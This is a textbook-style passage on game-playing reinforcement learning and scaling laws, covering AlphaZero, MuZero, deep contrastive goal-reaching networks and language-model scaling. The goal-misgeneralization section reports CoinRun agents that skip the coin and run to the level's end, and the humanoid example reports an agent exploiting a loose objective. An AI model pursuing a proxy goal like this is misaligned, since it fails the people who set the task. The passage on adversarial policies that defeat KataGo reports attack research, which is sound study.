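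| System | Input | Objective | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | The last four screens | Points | 49 Atari games | Over 75 per cent of a professional tester's score in 29 games |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The last eight board positions, plus the rules | Win, draw or loss | Chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go | Beat a leading program in all three |
| MuZero (2019) | Recent screens or board positions, without the rules | Points, or win, draw or loss | 57 Atari games, chess, shogi and Go | Matched AlphaZero at board games and set a new record on Atari |

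### Learning from scores and results

DeepMind first described DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2015. The network takes in the screen of an Atari 2600 video game and outputs a number Q for each joystick action. Q estimates how many points the player will go on to collect after taking that action. Training moves the estimate towards

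target = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the number of points just scored, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the highest Q on the next screen is 10 and γ is 0.99. The target is then 10.9, so a network that estimated 8 has an error of 2.9. Over many rounds of play, credit for points spreads back to the actions that made them possible.

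DQN used the same layers and settings for all 49 games and played each one for the equivalent of about 38 days. But it started training on each game with random weights, so nothing it learned in one game carried over to the next.

In board games the only score is the result. AlphaZero's network makes two predictions about a position: a probability p for each move, and an expected result v between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves with a high probability, good results so far and few previous tries. The share of simulations that go to each move, π, is usually a better guide than p because it reflects what the moves lead to. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network to match its own search by minimising

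loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the final result of a game the program played against itself and the sum runs over the possible moves. (The full formula adds a small penalty for large weights.) Better predictions make the search stronger, and the stronger search then supplies better targets.

AlphaZero started from random play and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips. It then beat Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. It also won 90 of 100 games against the shogi program Elmo and 60 of 100 against DeepMind's earlier Go program. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so its learned features replaced some of the search that Stockfish relied on.

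The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that DeepMind changed little more than the network's input and output layers from one board game to the next. This shows that the learning procedure was general, but no network ever learned both chess and shogi, so the work doesn't show whether knowing chess helps with shogi.

### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its features came from the rules, the network's design and the objective. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts among them. One of the team was Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. Their method had four steps:

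1. Take positions from 100,000 human games.
2. Calculate the value of each concept in each position, such as how safe the king is or whether a player can capture the queen. Some of these formulas came from Stockfish and the team wrote 116 more.
3. Record the activity of the network's 20 layers on the same positions.
4. For each layer, find a weighted sum of a few activity values that best predicts the concept, and test it on new positions.

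The team repeated this for many saved stages of training. For concepts with a range of values, they scored the predictions by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. To check that successful predictions were meaningful, they also tried to predict the concepts from the raw board and to predict random numbers from the network.

Many concepts became easier to predict after about 32,000 of the million training steps. By 64,000 steps, the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it was computing some of the opponent's replies before any search began. A second training run gave very similar results.

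The order in which the network learned features is relevant to how it prioritised them. Early in training, the pieces each side had left were the main predictor of the network's evaluation v, while king safety and mobility became important much later. The theory of Saxe and colleagues would predict this order if the remaining pieces are a better guide to who wins than king safety and mobility, but McGrath and colleagues did not test that explanation.

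These results are correlations, so they can't prove that the network used the concepts to choose moves, but the errors were informative. In all 12 positions where the prediction most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, while AlphaZero's network had to account for them. Human concepts also cover only part of what AlphaZero learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that do not appear in human games.

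### Predicting large boards from small ones

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to test the continuation premise on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex suits this test because it gets harder as the board gets larger. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones measured strength in Elo points, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins, and set perfect play at zero.

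For each board size, Jones took the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. Between the level of random play and perfect play, these ratings followed

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations and n is the length of the board's side. Ten times the compute adds 510 points. Each step up in board size costs 430 points, so keeping the same strength takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times, as much compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the time.

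Jones also fitted the formula to small boards only and used it to predict results on larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error fell exponentially as Jones included more board sizes. Strength rose smoothly, with no jumps that might suggest a key insight.

This is good evidence that the trend continues within one game. If the trend held, perfect play on an 11×11 board, a size people commonly play on, would take 49 times as much compute as on a 9×9 board. Each board size also had its own networks, so the formula predicts how strong a new specialist network will be, but not how well an existing network would play on a board size it wasn't trained on.

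A network can also make up for less training by searching more during play. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that a network with ten times the training compute could play as well with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. If one network needs to search 60 positions per move, another with ten times the training would need to search only four. The result surprised Jones, who had thought of computing during play as much less demanding than computing during training. Jones later reasoned that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might face.

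### MuZero's model of what matters

AlphaZero searched by applying the rules of the game. MuZero had to learn a substitute for them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which they trained together as one network:

s₀ = h(recent screens or boards)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

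The function h turns what the player sees into a hidden state s₀, which is a set of numbers. Given a hidden state and a possible action a, g predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The function f takes a hidden state and predicts the best move and the value, meaning the total future reward. MuZero can search through possible futures by applying g repeatedly, without predicting what the screen would look like.

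In training, the model takes five steps ahead from a real moment of play, using the actions the player actually took. At each step, the loss adds up three errors:

- the predicted reward against the reward that followed;
- the predicted value against the points or result that followed;
- the predicted move probabilities against those from the search.

The loss does not compare the hidden state with the screen or the board, so the model can represent the game in any way that gets those three predictions right.

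MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go. After more than ten years' worth of play on each Atari game, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, with both measured relative to random play. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester averaged 4,753. Players must make a long series of correct moves before they earn any points. If no points ever arrive, a model that always predicts zero makes no error in reward or value, so training does not push it to represent the keys and ladders.

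An example shows what information such a model can discard. Suppose the screen shows a door on the left or right and a lamp that is red or blue. The player can go left, go right or press a button that changes the lamp's colour. Going left or right ends the game, and going through the door earns 1 point.

| Door | Lamp | Points for going left | Points for going right | Points for pressing | Best move |
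|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| Left | Blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| Right | Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Right | Blue | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |

The lamp doesn't affect any of these numbers, so the hidden state only needs to record which side the door is on, and g can treat the button as doing nothing. The model would then plan perfectly even though it would be wrong about the next screen.

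If the player instead earns a point for ending the game with the lamp blue, it should press the button when the lamp is red and leave it alone when the lamp is blue. But both colours give the same hidden state, so the player must follow the same plan for both and succeeds only half the time, however far ahead it searches. Engineers have to retrain h to detect the colour and g to predict what the button does.

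*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states formally that a model can be exactly right for a chosen set of behaviours and value functions and still be a poor model of the world.

### Reusing the model for a new goal

The loss allows MuZero to discard such details but doesn't require it to, so researchers have examined what trained models keep. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In Chaser, a maze game, the hidden state for the current moment contained the precise position of the player's character, but this was lost when the model predicted five steps ahead. That position surely matters for scoring, so the model was losing useful information as well as irrelevant detail.

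Pictures decoded from hidden states can mislead, though. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) also decoded hidden states, and recovered board positions well but not the ball in Breakout. The same network averaged 359 points at Breakout, against about 30 for the human tester in the MuZero study, which would be hard without tracking the ball. The ball covers few pixels, so the decoder probably missed it even though the network had represented it.

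Tests on new tasks measure generality more directly. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pushing an object or picking it up.

| Training set | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks, no further training | Success on new tasks after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 45 tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |

MuZero learned the new tasks faster than an agent starting from scratch, so there was some transfer. Adding a loss term for reproducing the picture made little difference on these tasks, although it had improved scores on new levels of familiar video games. Something besides discarded information must therefore have limited transfer. The agent also had to find out what each new task rewarded, and Anand and colleagues suspect this may have been the main difficulty.

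Another obstacle is that MuZero learns mostly about the consequences of the actions it usually takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that its predictions got worse for sequences of actions it rarely took. When the researchers let it search without steering it towards its usual moves, planning failed completely in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A new goal often requires moves that were rare under the old one, and the model is least reliable at predicting the results of those moves.

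### Wrong goals and unusual opponents

An agent can learn the wrong goal when two features predict the reward equally well in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end. They still jumped gaps and avoided enemies, so their skills carried over to the new levels even though the intended goal did not.

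This failure resembles that of the image network that learned the positions of stars and moons instead of their shapes, except that here the mistake affects a whole series of actions. Placing the coin at random in only 2 per cent of training levels made the failure much less common. That benefit from more varied training supports the optimists' view of breadth, but the researchers knew which two cues to separate, and designers of a more complicated task may not.

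Self-play has a related gap, because it covers only the positions that a program and its recent versions tend to reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned by a method like AlphaZero's. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent. It let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded the ring of stones KataGo had formed. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. A strong human player learned this method and used it to win without a computer's help.

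This attack has been hard to defend against. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on examples of the attack, training against a series of new attackers, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same encirclement. The transformer also lost, which suggests that convolutional layers are not the only cause of the weakness.

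A player who understands when a group is about to die can recognize this in a group of any shape, but KataGo had apparently learned something that works for the shapes common in strong play. So even in a game with simple rules, and after millions of games, the features that most improve performance on the objective can be less general than the results suggest.

### One network for many games

All these networks were specialists, so their failures don't show what broader training would do. In May 2022 DeepMind tested broader training with Gato (Reed et al., *A Generalist Agent*). This single network of 1.2 billion weights played Atari games, captioned pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of 604 simulated control tasks.

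Gato learned its control tasks by imitating recorded behaviour, mostly from specialist networks that had each learned one task by reward. It shows that one network can hold many skills, which is evidence for data assimilation. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) emphasises that transfer is a separate achievement, and Gato's transfer was uneven. Its earlier training helped it learn some tasks that had been left out of that training, but not an Atari boxing game, whose images looked unlike the rest of its data.

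Nando de Freitas, who worked on Gato, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that progress was now a matter of scale. Marcus replied that Gato still made bizarre errors, and quoted Murray Shanahan, also of DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would produce human-level generalisation. Gato's results support Shanahan's view, since most of them came from tasks it had trained on.

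Newer agents do better on games they have not seen. Many start from models already trained on large amounts of text and images. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports an agent that matched or came close to human players in most of a set of unfamiliar web games. It also did well in the shooting game Doom and in 3D mazes that were new to it. However, the web scores are the best of at least five attempts, so they don't show how reliably the agent plays that well.

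To establish positive transfer, researchers need to compare broad training with narrow training. *D2E* (2025) did this for a simpler task, inferring a player's key presses and mouse movements from a recording of the game. A model trained on several games was compared with single-game models on two unseen games. It matched or slightly beat them on Battlefield 6, which resembled a training game, and more than doubled their score on the other, from about 12 to nearly 28 per cent. The survey of AI for games describes a small model that learned from two or three browser games and then completed the first task in two new ones in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, while the best comparison models completed it in 19 and 12.

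Skills from games may carry over to other subjects. *Stratagem* (2026) trained language models by having them play games against themselves, and found that training on several games beat training on one in six of nine tests. The gains on two mathematics competitions were 6.7 and 2.5 percentage points. Those tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so the gains are about two extra correct answers on the first and one on the second, which could easily be chance.

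Training on one task can also make a model worse at others. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one type of visual problem at a time and tested them on the others. Training on reasoning puzzles helped with many of the others, while training on geometry helped least and lowered some other scores. In games that take many moves, models improved mostly at the game they had trained on. Training on a game about crossing a frozen lake lowered scores at 2048, a game of merging numbered tiles, because the habits learned in the first game were wrong for 2048.

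*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tested whether language-model agents can carry a rule from one version of a game to another. Each agent played ten rounds of an unfamiliar game. The underlying rule stayed the same, but the layout either stayed fixed or changed each round. Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini Flash models improved much more slowly when the layout changed, which suggests that much of what they learned was tied to a particular layout. The changes slowed Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 less. The agents that did best could identify why an action had worked and find where the same conditions held in the new layout.

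## Thousand-layer networks that learn to reach goals

MuZero had one goal built into its training, so a new goal meant retraining it. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks that take the goal as an input, so the same network can pursue many goals. They made these networks up to 1,024 layers deep, while most earlier work in reinforcement learning used two to five. The paper, which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tests the scaling argument almost literally by adding layers to a network that pursues goals.

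### Why reinforcement learning stayed shallow

By 2021, image and language networks usually improved when researchers made them larger, but networks trained by reward often did not. *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) compared networks with two and four hidden layers on 15 simulated control tasks. The deeper networks scored higher on some tasks and lower on many others. Bjorck and colleagues blamed unstable training, because the gradients of a deep network that failed had grown and spiked. Its training error had also risen sharply, which is evidence against overfitting. An overfitted network memorises a small set of experiences, so it makes few errors on them.

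Part of the trouble is that the training targets keep changing. DQN's target includes the network's own estimate for the next screen, and the data change whenever the agent's behaviour does. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this problem in an image classifier by periodically shuffling the labels during training. Shallow networks partly recovered, but deep ones collapsed. In Atari games, deeper networks had more inactive units, and their gradients shrank towards zero.

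Wang and colleagues also point to a lack of information. An agent that gets one reward after a long series of actions learns very little from each attempt, but a large network has many weights to set.

### Learning which actions lead where

Contrastive reinforcement learning gets more information out of each attempt. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, which uses no rewards or demonstrations. It repeats these steps:

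1. Give the agent a goal, let it act, and store the run whether or not it succeeds.
2. Pick a state and action from a stored run, along with a state that came later in the same run.
3. Pick later states from other runs for comparison.
4. Train a scoring network to tell which later state belongs with the state and action.
5. Train a second network, the policy, to choose actions that score highly for a given goal.

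The scoring network has two halves. One turns a state s and action a into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state g into a list ψ(g). The score is higher when the two lists are closer together:

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖

If g₁ is the state that really came later, the loss for one example is

loss = −ln( exp f(s, a, g₁) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including g₁.

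Suppose an agent in the hall of a house turns left and later reaches the kitchen. In one other run it reaches the garden, and in another the attic.

| Later state | Distance | Score f | exp f | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (same run) | 1 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| Garden (another run) | 2 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| Attic (another run) | 3 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

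The loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41. As in an image classifier, each error is the right answer minus the probability, so training pulls "hall, turn left" towards the kitchen and pushes it away from the other two. If the distances become 0.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the probability of the kitchen rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

Now suppose that "hall, turn right" is at distance 2 from the kitchen and 1 from the garden. An agent can use the same scores for both goals, turning left to reach the kitchen and right to reach the garden. Eysenbach and colleagues proved, for a closely related loss, that a perfectly learned score measures how much more likely a future state is after this action than in general. How common the state is in general doesn't depend on the action, so the highest-scoring action is the one most likely to lead to it.

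Failed runs are useful too, because an agent that misses its goal still reaches some other state. Wang and colleagues compared 512 candidates at a time, and picking one of them provides up to 9 bits of information, while an ordinary reward that never arrives provides almost none. People still influence what the agent pursues, because they decide which properties of a state count as a goal and which goals to set.

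### Ten tasks and up to 1,024 layers

Wang and colleagues used ten tasks based on JaxGCRL, a fast simulator and benchmark that Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) described in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*. A robot arm moves objects in three tasks, a four-legged "ant" crosses a maze in four, and a humanoid walks to a target in three, two of which include a maze. Each attempt lasts 1,000 time steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps it spends near the goal.

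They deepened the policy and both halves of the scoring network together. Every four layers form a block with a residual connection, which adds the block's output to its input:

output = input + F(input)

A block therefore only has to learn a change to what it receives, and gradients can pass down through the addition without fading. Each layer also normalises its activity to keep it in a steady range. According to Latent Space's *[NeurIPS Best Paper] 1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, an interview with the team, doubling the depth at first made results worse, but performance in one task jumped when they doubled it again and added residual connections and normalisation.

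| Task | Steps near goal, 4 layers | Steps near goal, 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm, hard pushing | 171 | 410 | 2.4× |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
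| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2- to 50-fold. The largest ratios come from tasks where the shallow network scored almost nothing, so the step counts are more informative. With the 1,051-fold gain, the humanoid went from almost never reaching the goal to spending 6 per cent of its time there.

The 64-layer agents beat all the other methods on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were the two humanoid mazes, where SAC, a standard method that learns from reward, did about as well with a shallow network. In the U-shaped maze, SAC trained for 3 hours and the 64-layer agent trained for 47.

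### The humanoid that went over the wall

On open ground, humanoids with 4-layer networks fell over or threw themselves at the target, while those with 16 layers walked to it upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall stands between the humanoid and the goal, a humanoid with a 64-layer network struggled and collapsed, while one with 256 layers learned to fold forward and lever itself over the wall, or to sit on top and wriggle across. This was quicker than walking round, as d'Oleire Uquillas notes in *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*. Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier goal-reaching method that had produced such behaviour in a humanoid.

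Scores in this maze kept rising as depth increased to 1,024 layers, though only the scoring network was that deep. The policy had 512 layers because its loss exploded at the start of training when it had more. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a 4-layer network.

Performance tended to jump at a particular depth, which ranged from 8 layers in the ant's big maze to 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped one. The scoring may exaggerate these jumps. An agent that gets most of the way round a maze scores zero, just like one that never moves, so steady progress can look sudden. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in two games. Average scores were hard to predict from smaller training runs, but Elo ratings, based on which agent did better on each level, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Scoring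 cannot explain the change from falling to walking, which is visible in the agent's movements. Zheng and colleagues varied the width of their networks, not the depth, and they doubt that every environment has such a scaling law.

### Depth compared with size

A layer connecting n units to n others has n² weights, so doubling a network's depth roughly doubles its weights, while doubling its width quadruples them. Wang and colleagues found that wider networks did better, but 8 layers of 256 units beat 4 layers of 2,048 in all three tasks they compared. By the n² formula, the deeper network had about half a million weights and the wider one about 17 million, so the number of weights can't explain the result. This finding fits Sutskever's view that depth matters because it lets a network take more steps in sequence.

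To find out how depth helps, Wang and colleagues had one network collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow, both did badly. So deeper networks make better use of good data and also explore well enough to obtain it. But depth may not be why the agents explore in the first place. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues studied a single-goal version of the method and traced its exploration to how it compresses states into a few dimensions, not to its use of neural networks.

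Depth also changed which features the scoring network used. In one maze, the ant has to start by moving away from its goal. A 4-layer network gave high scores to places near the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, whereas a 64-layer network's scores followed the route through the maze. Straight-line distance is a shortcut, like using grass to recognize cows, and here the larger network stopped relying on it. Most of the large image models that Sarridis and colleagues tested still relied on their shortcuts. The difference probably comes from the data. An agent exploring a maze keeps producing runs in which two places on either side of a wall are many steps apart, so the shortcut keeps causing errors that a network with enough layers can correct.

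### Goals outside the training set

Wang and colleagues also tested whether agents could reach goals unlike those they had practised. They trained ants in a U-shaped maze with starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then set goals up to about 6 units away on the other side of the wall. Reaching these goals required combining short, familiar trips into a longer one, which researchers call stitching. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. Those with 16 layers did moderately well, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goal.

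This is generalisation, and it improved with depth. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) also reports that larger scoring networks narrow the performance gap between practised and new combinations, for contrastive learning and for methods that predict reward. But every test goal was in the maze where the ant had trained, and reaching it took the same kind of movement as in training.

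### Where depth did not help

When Wang and colleagues deepened SAC and TD3, another method that learns from reward, performance stayed the same or fell beyond 4 layers. They concluded that the contrastive method was the key to benefiting from depth. That may be too strong, because depth can help other methods too, with different engineering. Creus Castanyer and colleagues got deep networks to learn from reward by connecting the image-processing layers directly to every later layer, or by changing the method of gradient descent. With both changes, their agent beat the original in 90 per cent of 57 Atari games.

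When the agent had to learn from a fixed dataset, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered contrastive learning's performance on two of three tasks and slightly raised it on the third. Such an agent can't use a better policy to gather better data, but that is probably only part of the reason, since the deep learner in the earlier experiment did well on data it had not collected.

Later work has extended the result and made depth less important. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) used Wang's network design with a different objective, predicting when an agent will reach a goal. Its 32-layer agents clearly beat 64-layer contrastive agents on 7 of 12 tasks. In a maze four times the usual size, they succeeded over 80 per cent of the time, compared with under 30 per cent for contrastive learning.

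Their first version also showed how closely behaviour follows the objective. Going from 4 to 32 layers raised the humanoid's success rate from below 40 per cent to 100 per cent, but the humanoid reached the target by lunging at full speed and then fell over, because the objective didn't require it to stay there. When the researchers changed the objective to require staying at the target for several steps, the humanoid slowed down and kept its balance.

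Changes other than added depth have helped too. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, including two of Wang's co-authors, trained the network to score sequences of actions instead of single ones. This raised success rates for the benchmark's default network by an average of 93 per cent across 11 movement and navigation tasks. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) measures distances between states in a curved space. On the one fixed dataset where depth had helped, its agent succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 70 per cent for a 64-layer network. *ANCRe* (2026) reran Wang's method with 16 and 64 layers and found that standard residual networks make poor use of the extra layers.

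### New behaviour in one simulated world

These experiments are good evidence for data assimilation. Deeper networks did better with the same experience. They also improved when Wang and colleagues used larger batches of data, while shallow networks changed little. The results give less support to the claim that scale is enough than to the claim that scale and new methods make each other more useful. Extra layers helped only alongside residual connections, normalisation, a suitable objective and a simulator fast enough to supply hundreds of millions of steps.

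The evidence for breadth is much weaker. The humanoid learned to vault a wall without being programmed to, but its body, the wall and the goal were all present in training, and vaulting was another way to reach that goal. This surprising solution shows that the search for solutions was effective, but it isn't evidence that learning transfers to new tasks. The only new tasks here were longer trips through a familiar maze.

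The kinds of goals were also limited. Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark suits goals that a single state can express, and that it assumes the agent can observe everything relevant. It would suit a task like moving a cube to a given place, but not finding out why a machine keeps stopping.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. The humanoid's network takes in 268 numbers about its body and surroundings, while the arm's cube-pushing network takes in 17, so neither network can accept the other's input. To test the breadth premise, they would have needed to train one network on all ten tasks and see whether it learned an eleventh faster than a network trained only on that task.

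## What scaling laws for language models predict

Wang and colleagues enlarged networks that each learned one task in a simulator. A language model has a much broader training set, because people write about almost everything, and its objective is the same for every subject. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a passage. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that followed. If p is 1/2 the loss is 0.69, and if p is 1/4 the loss is 1.39. An average loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

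As researchers add data, weights or compute, a language model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which lets them estimate a large model's error before training it. These curves are the most precise evidence available on how well models absorb training data and continue text.

### Measuring a learning curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. Their procedure, which used about 50 years of processor time, had four steps:

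1. Shuffle a large training set and take samples of increasing size, each about twice as large as the last.
2. Set aside test examples that appear in none of the samples.
3. For each sample, train networks of many sizes and keep the one with the lowest test error.
4. Plot error against the amount of data, with both axes logarithmic, and fit a straight line.

A straight line on such a plot represents a power law. Error is proportional to D^−b, where D is the amount of data, so every doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor. The exponent b sets how fast the error falls.

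| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Naming photographs | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.0936 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but text prediction clearly improves very slowly.

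The straight line appears only if the network grows with the data. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million weights stayed close to the line for longer. The larger networks kept benefiting from data that the smaller ones could no longer use, which is the data-assimilation premise in its simplest form.

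The line also holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, ambiguous or mislabelled examples must eventually stop the error from falling, although Hestness and colleagues had not reached that point on any real task.

They also found that better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. If that held in general, a better design would reduce the data needed by the same proportion at every scale.

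### Kaplan's laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements to transformers. Amodei was one of the authors. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one resource limited the model, the loss followed one of three formulas:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

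L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of weights, excluding those that convert tokens into numbers, and D is the number of tokens. C is compute, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The third formula assumes the best split of compute between model size and training.

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (a factor of 10^−0.05, or 0.89). A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 per cent, and halving it would take about a million times as much (2²⁰). Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off at the upper end of the range they tested, although they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

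The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer model with a similar number of weights. In Wang's mazes, by contrast, agents with shallow networks fell over, while those with deeper networks reached the goal. So what counts as "scale" depends on the problem, and a law fitted to one kind of training may not apply to another.

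Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training pages. The loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as the loss on familiar text fell. This is modest support for the breadth premise, because the models were learning more than the patterns specific to one collection of web pages, though the task was still next-token prediction.

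Their formulas also implied that most new compute should go into larger models. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 5.4 times the weights but train on only 1.9 times the text. The developers of several of the largest models then followed this approach. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

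### Chinchilla and the two-part law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of compute and varied the size of the model. Small models lacked capacity and large ones used up the compute before they had been trained on enough text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate.

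Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate schedule. Engineers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and took the results for shorter training from partway through, when the rate was still high. This made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

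Hoffmann and colleagues combined size and data in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is not fully predictable. Nobody can be sure what follows "She was born in".
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, even with unlimited training.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

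The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For Gopher, 300 billion raised to the power 0.28 is about 1,635, so the data term is 410.7/1,635, or 0.251. The other terms work the same way.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
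| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

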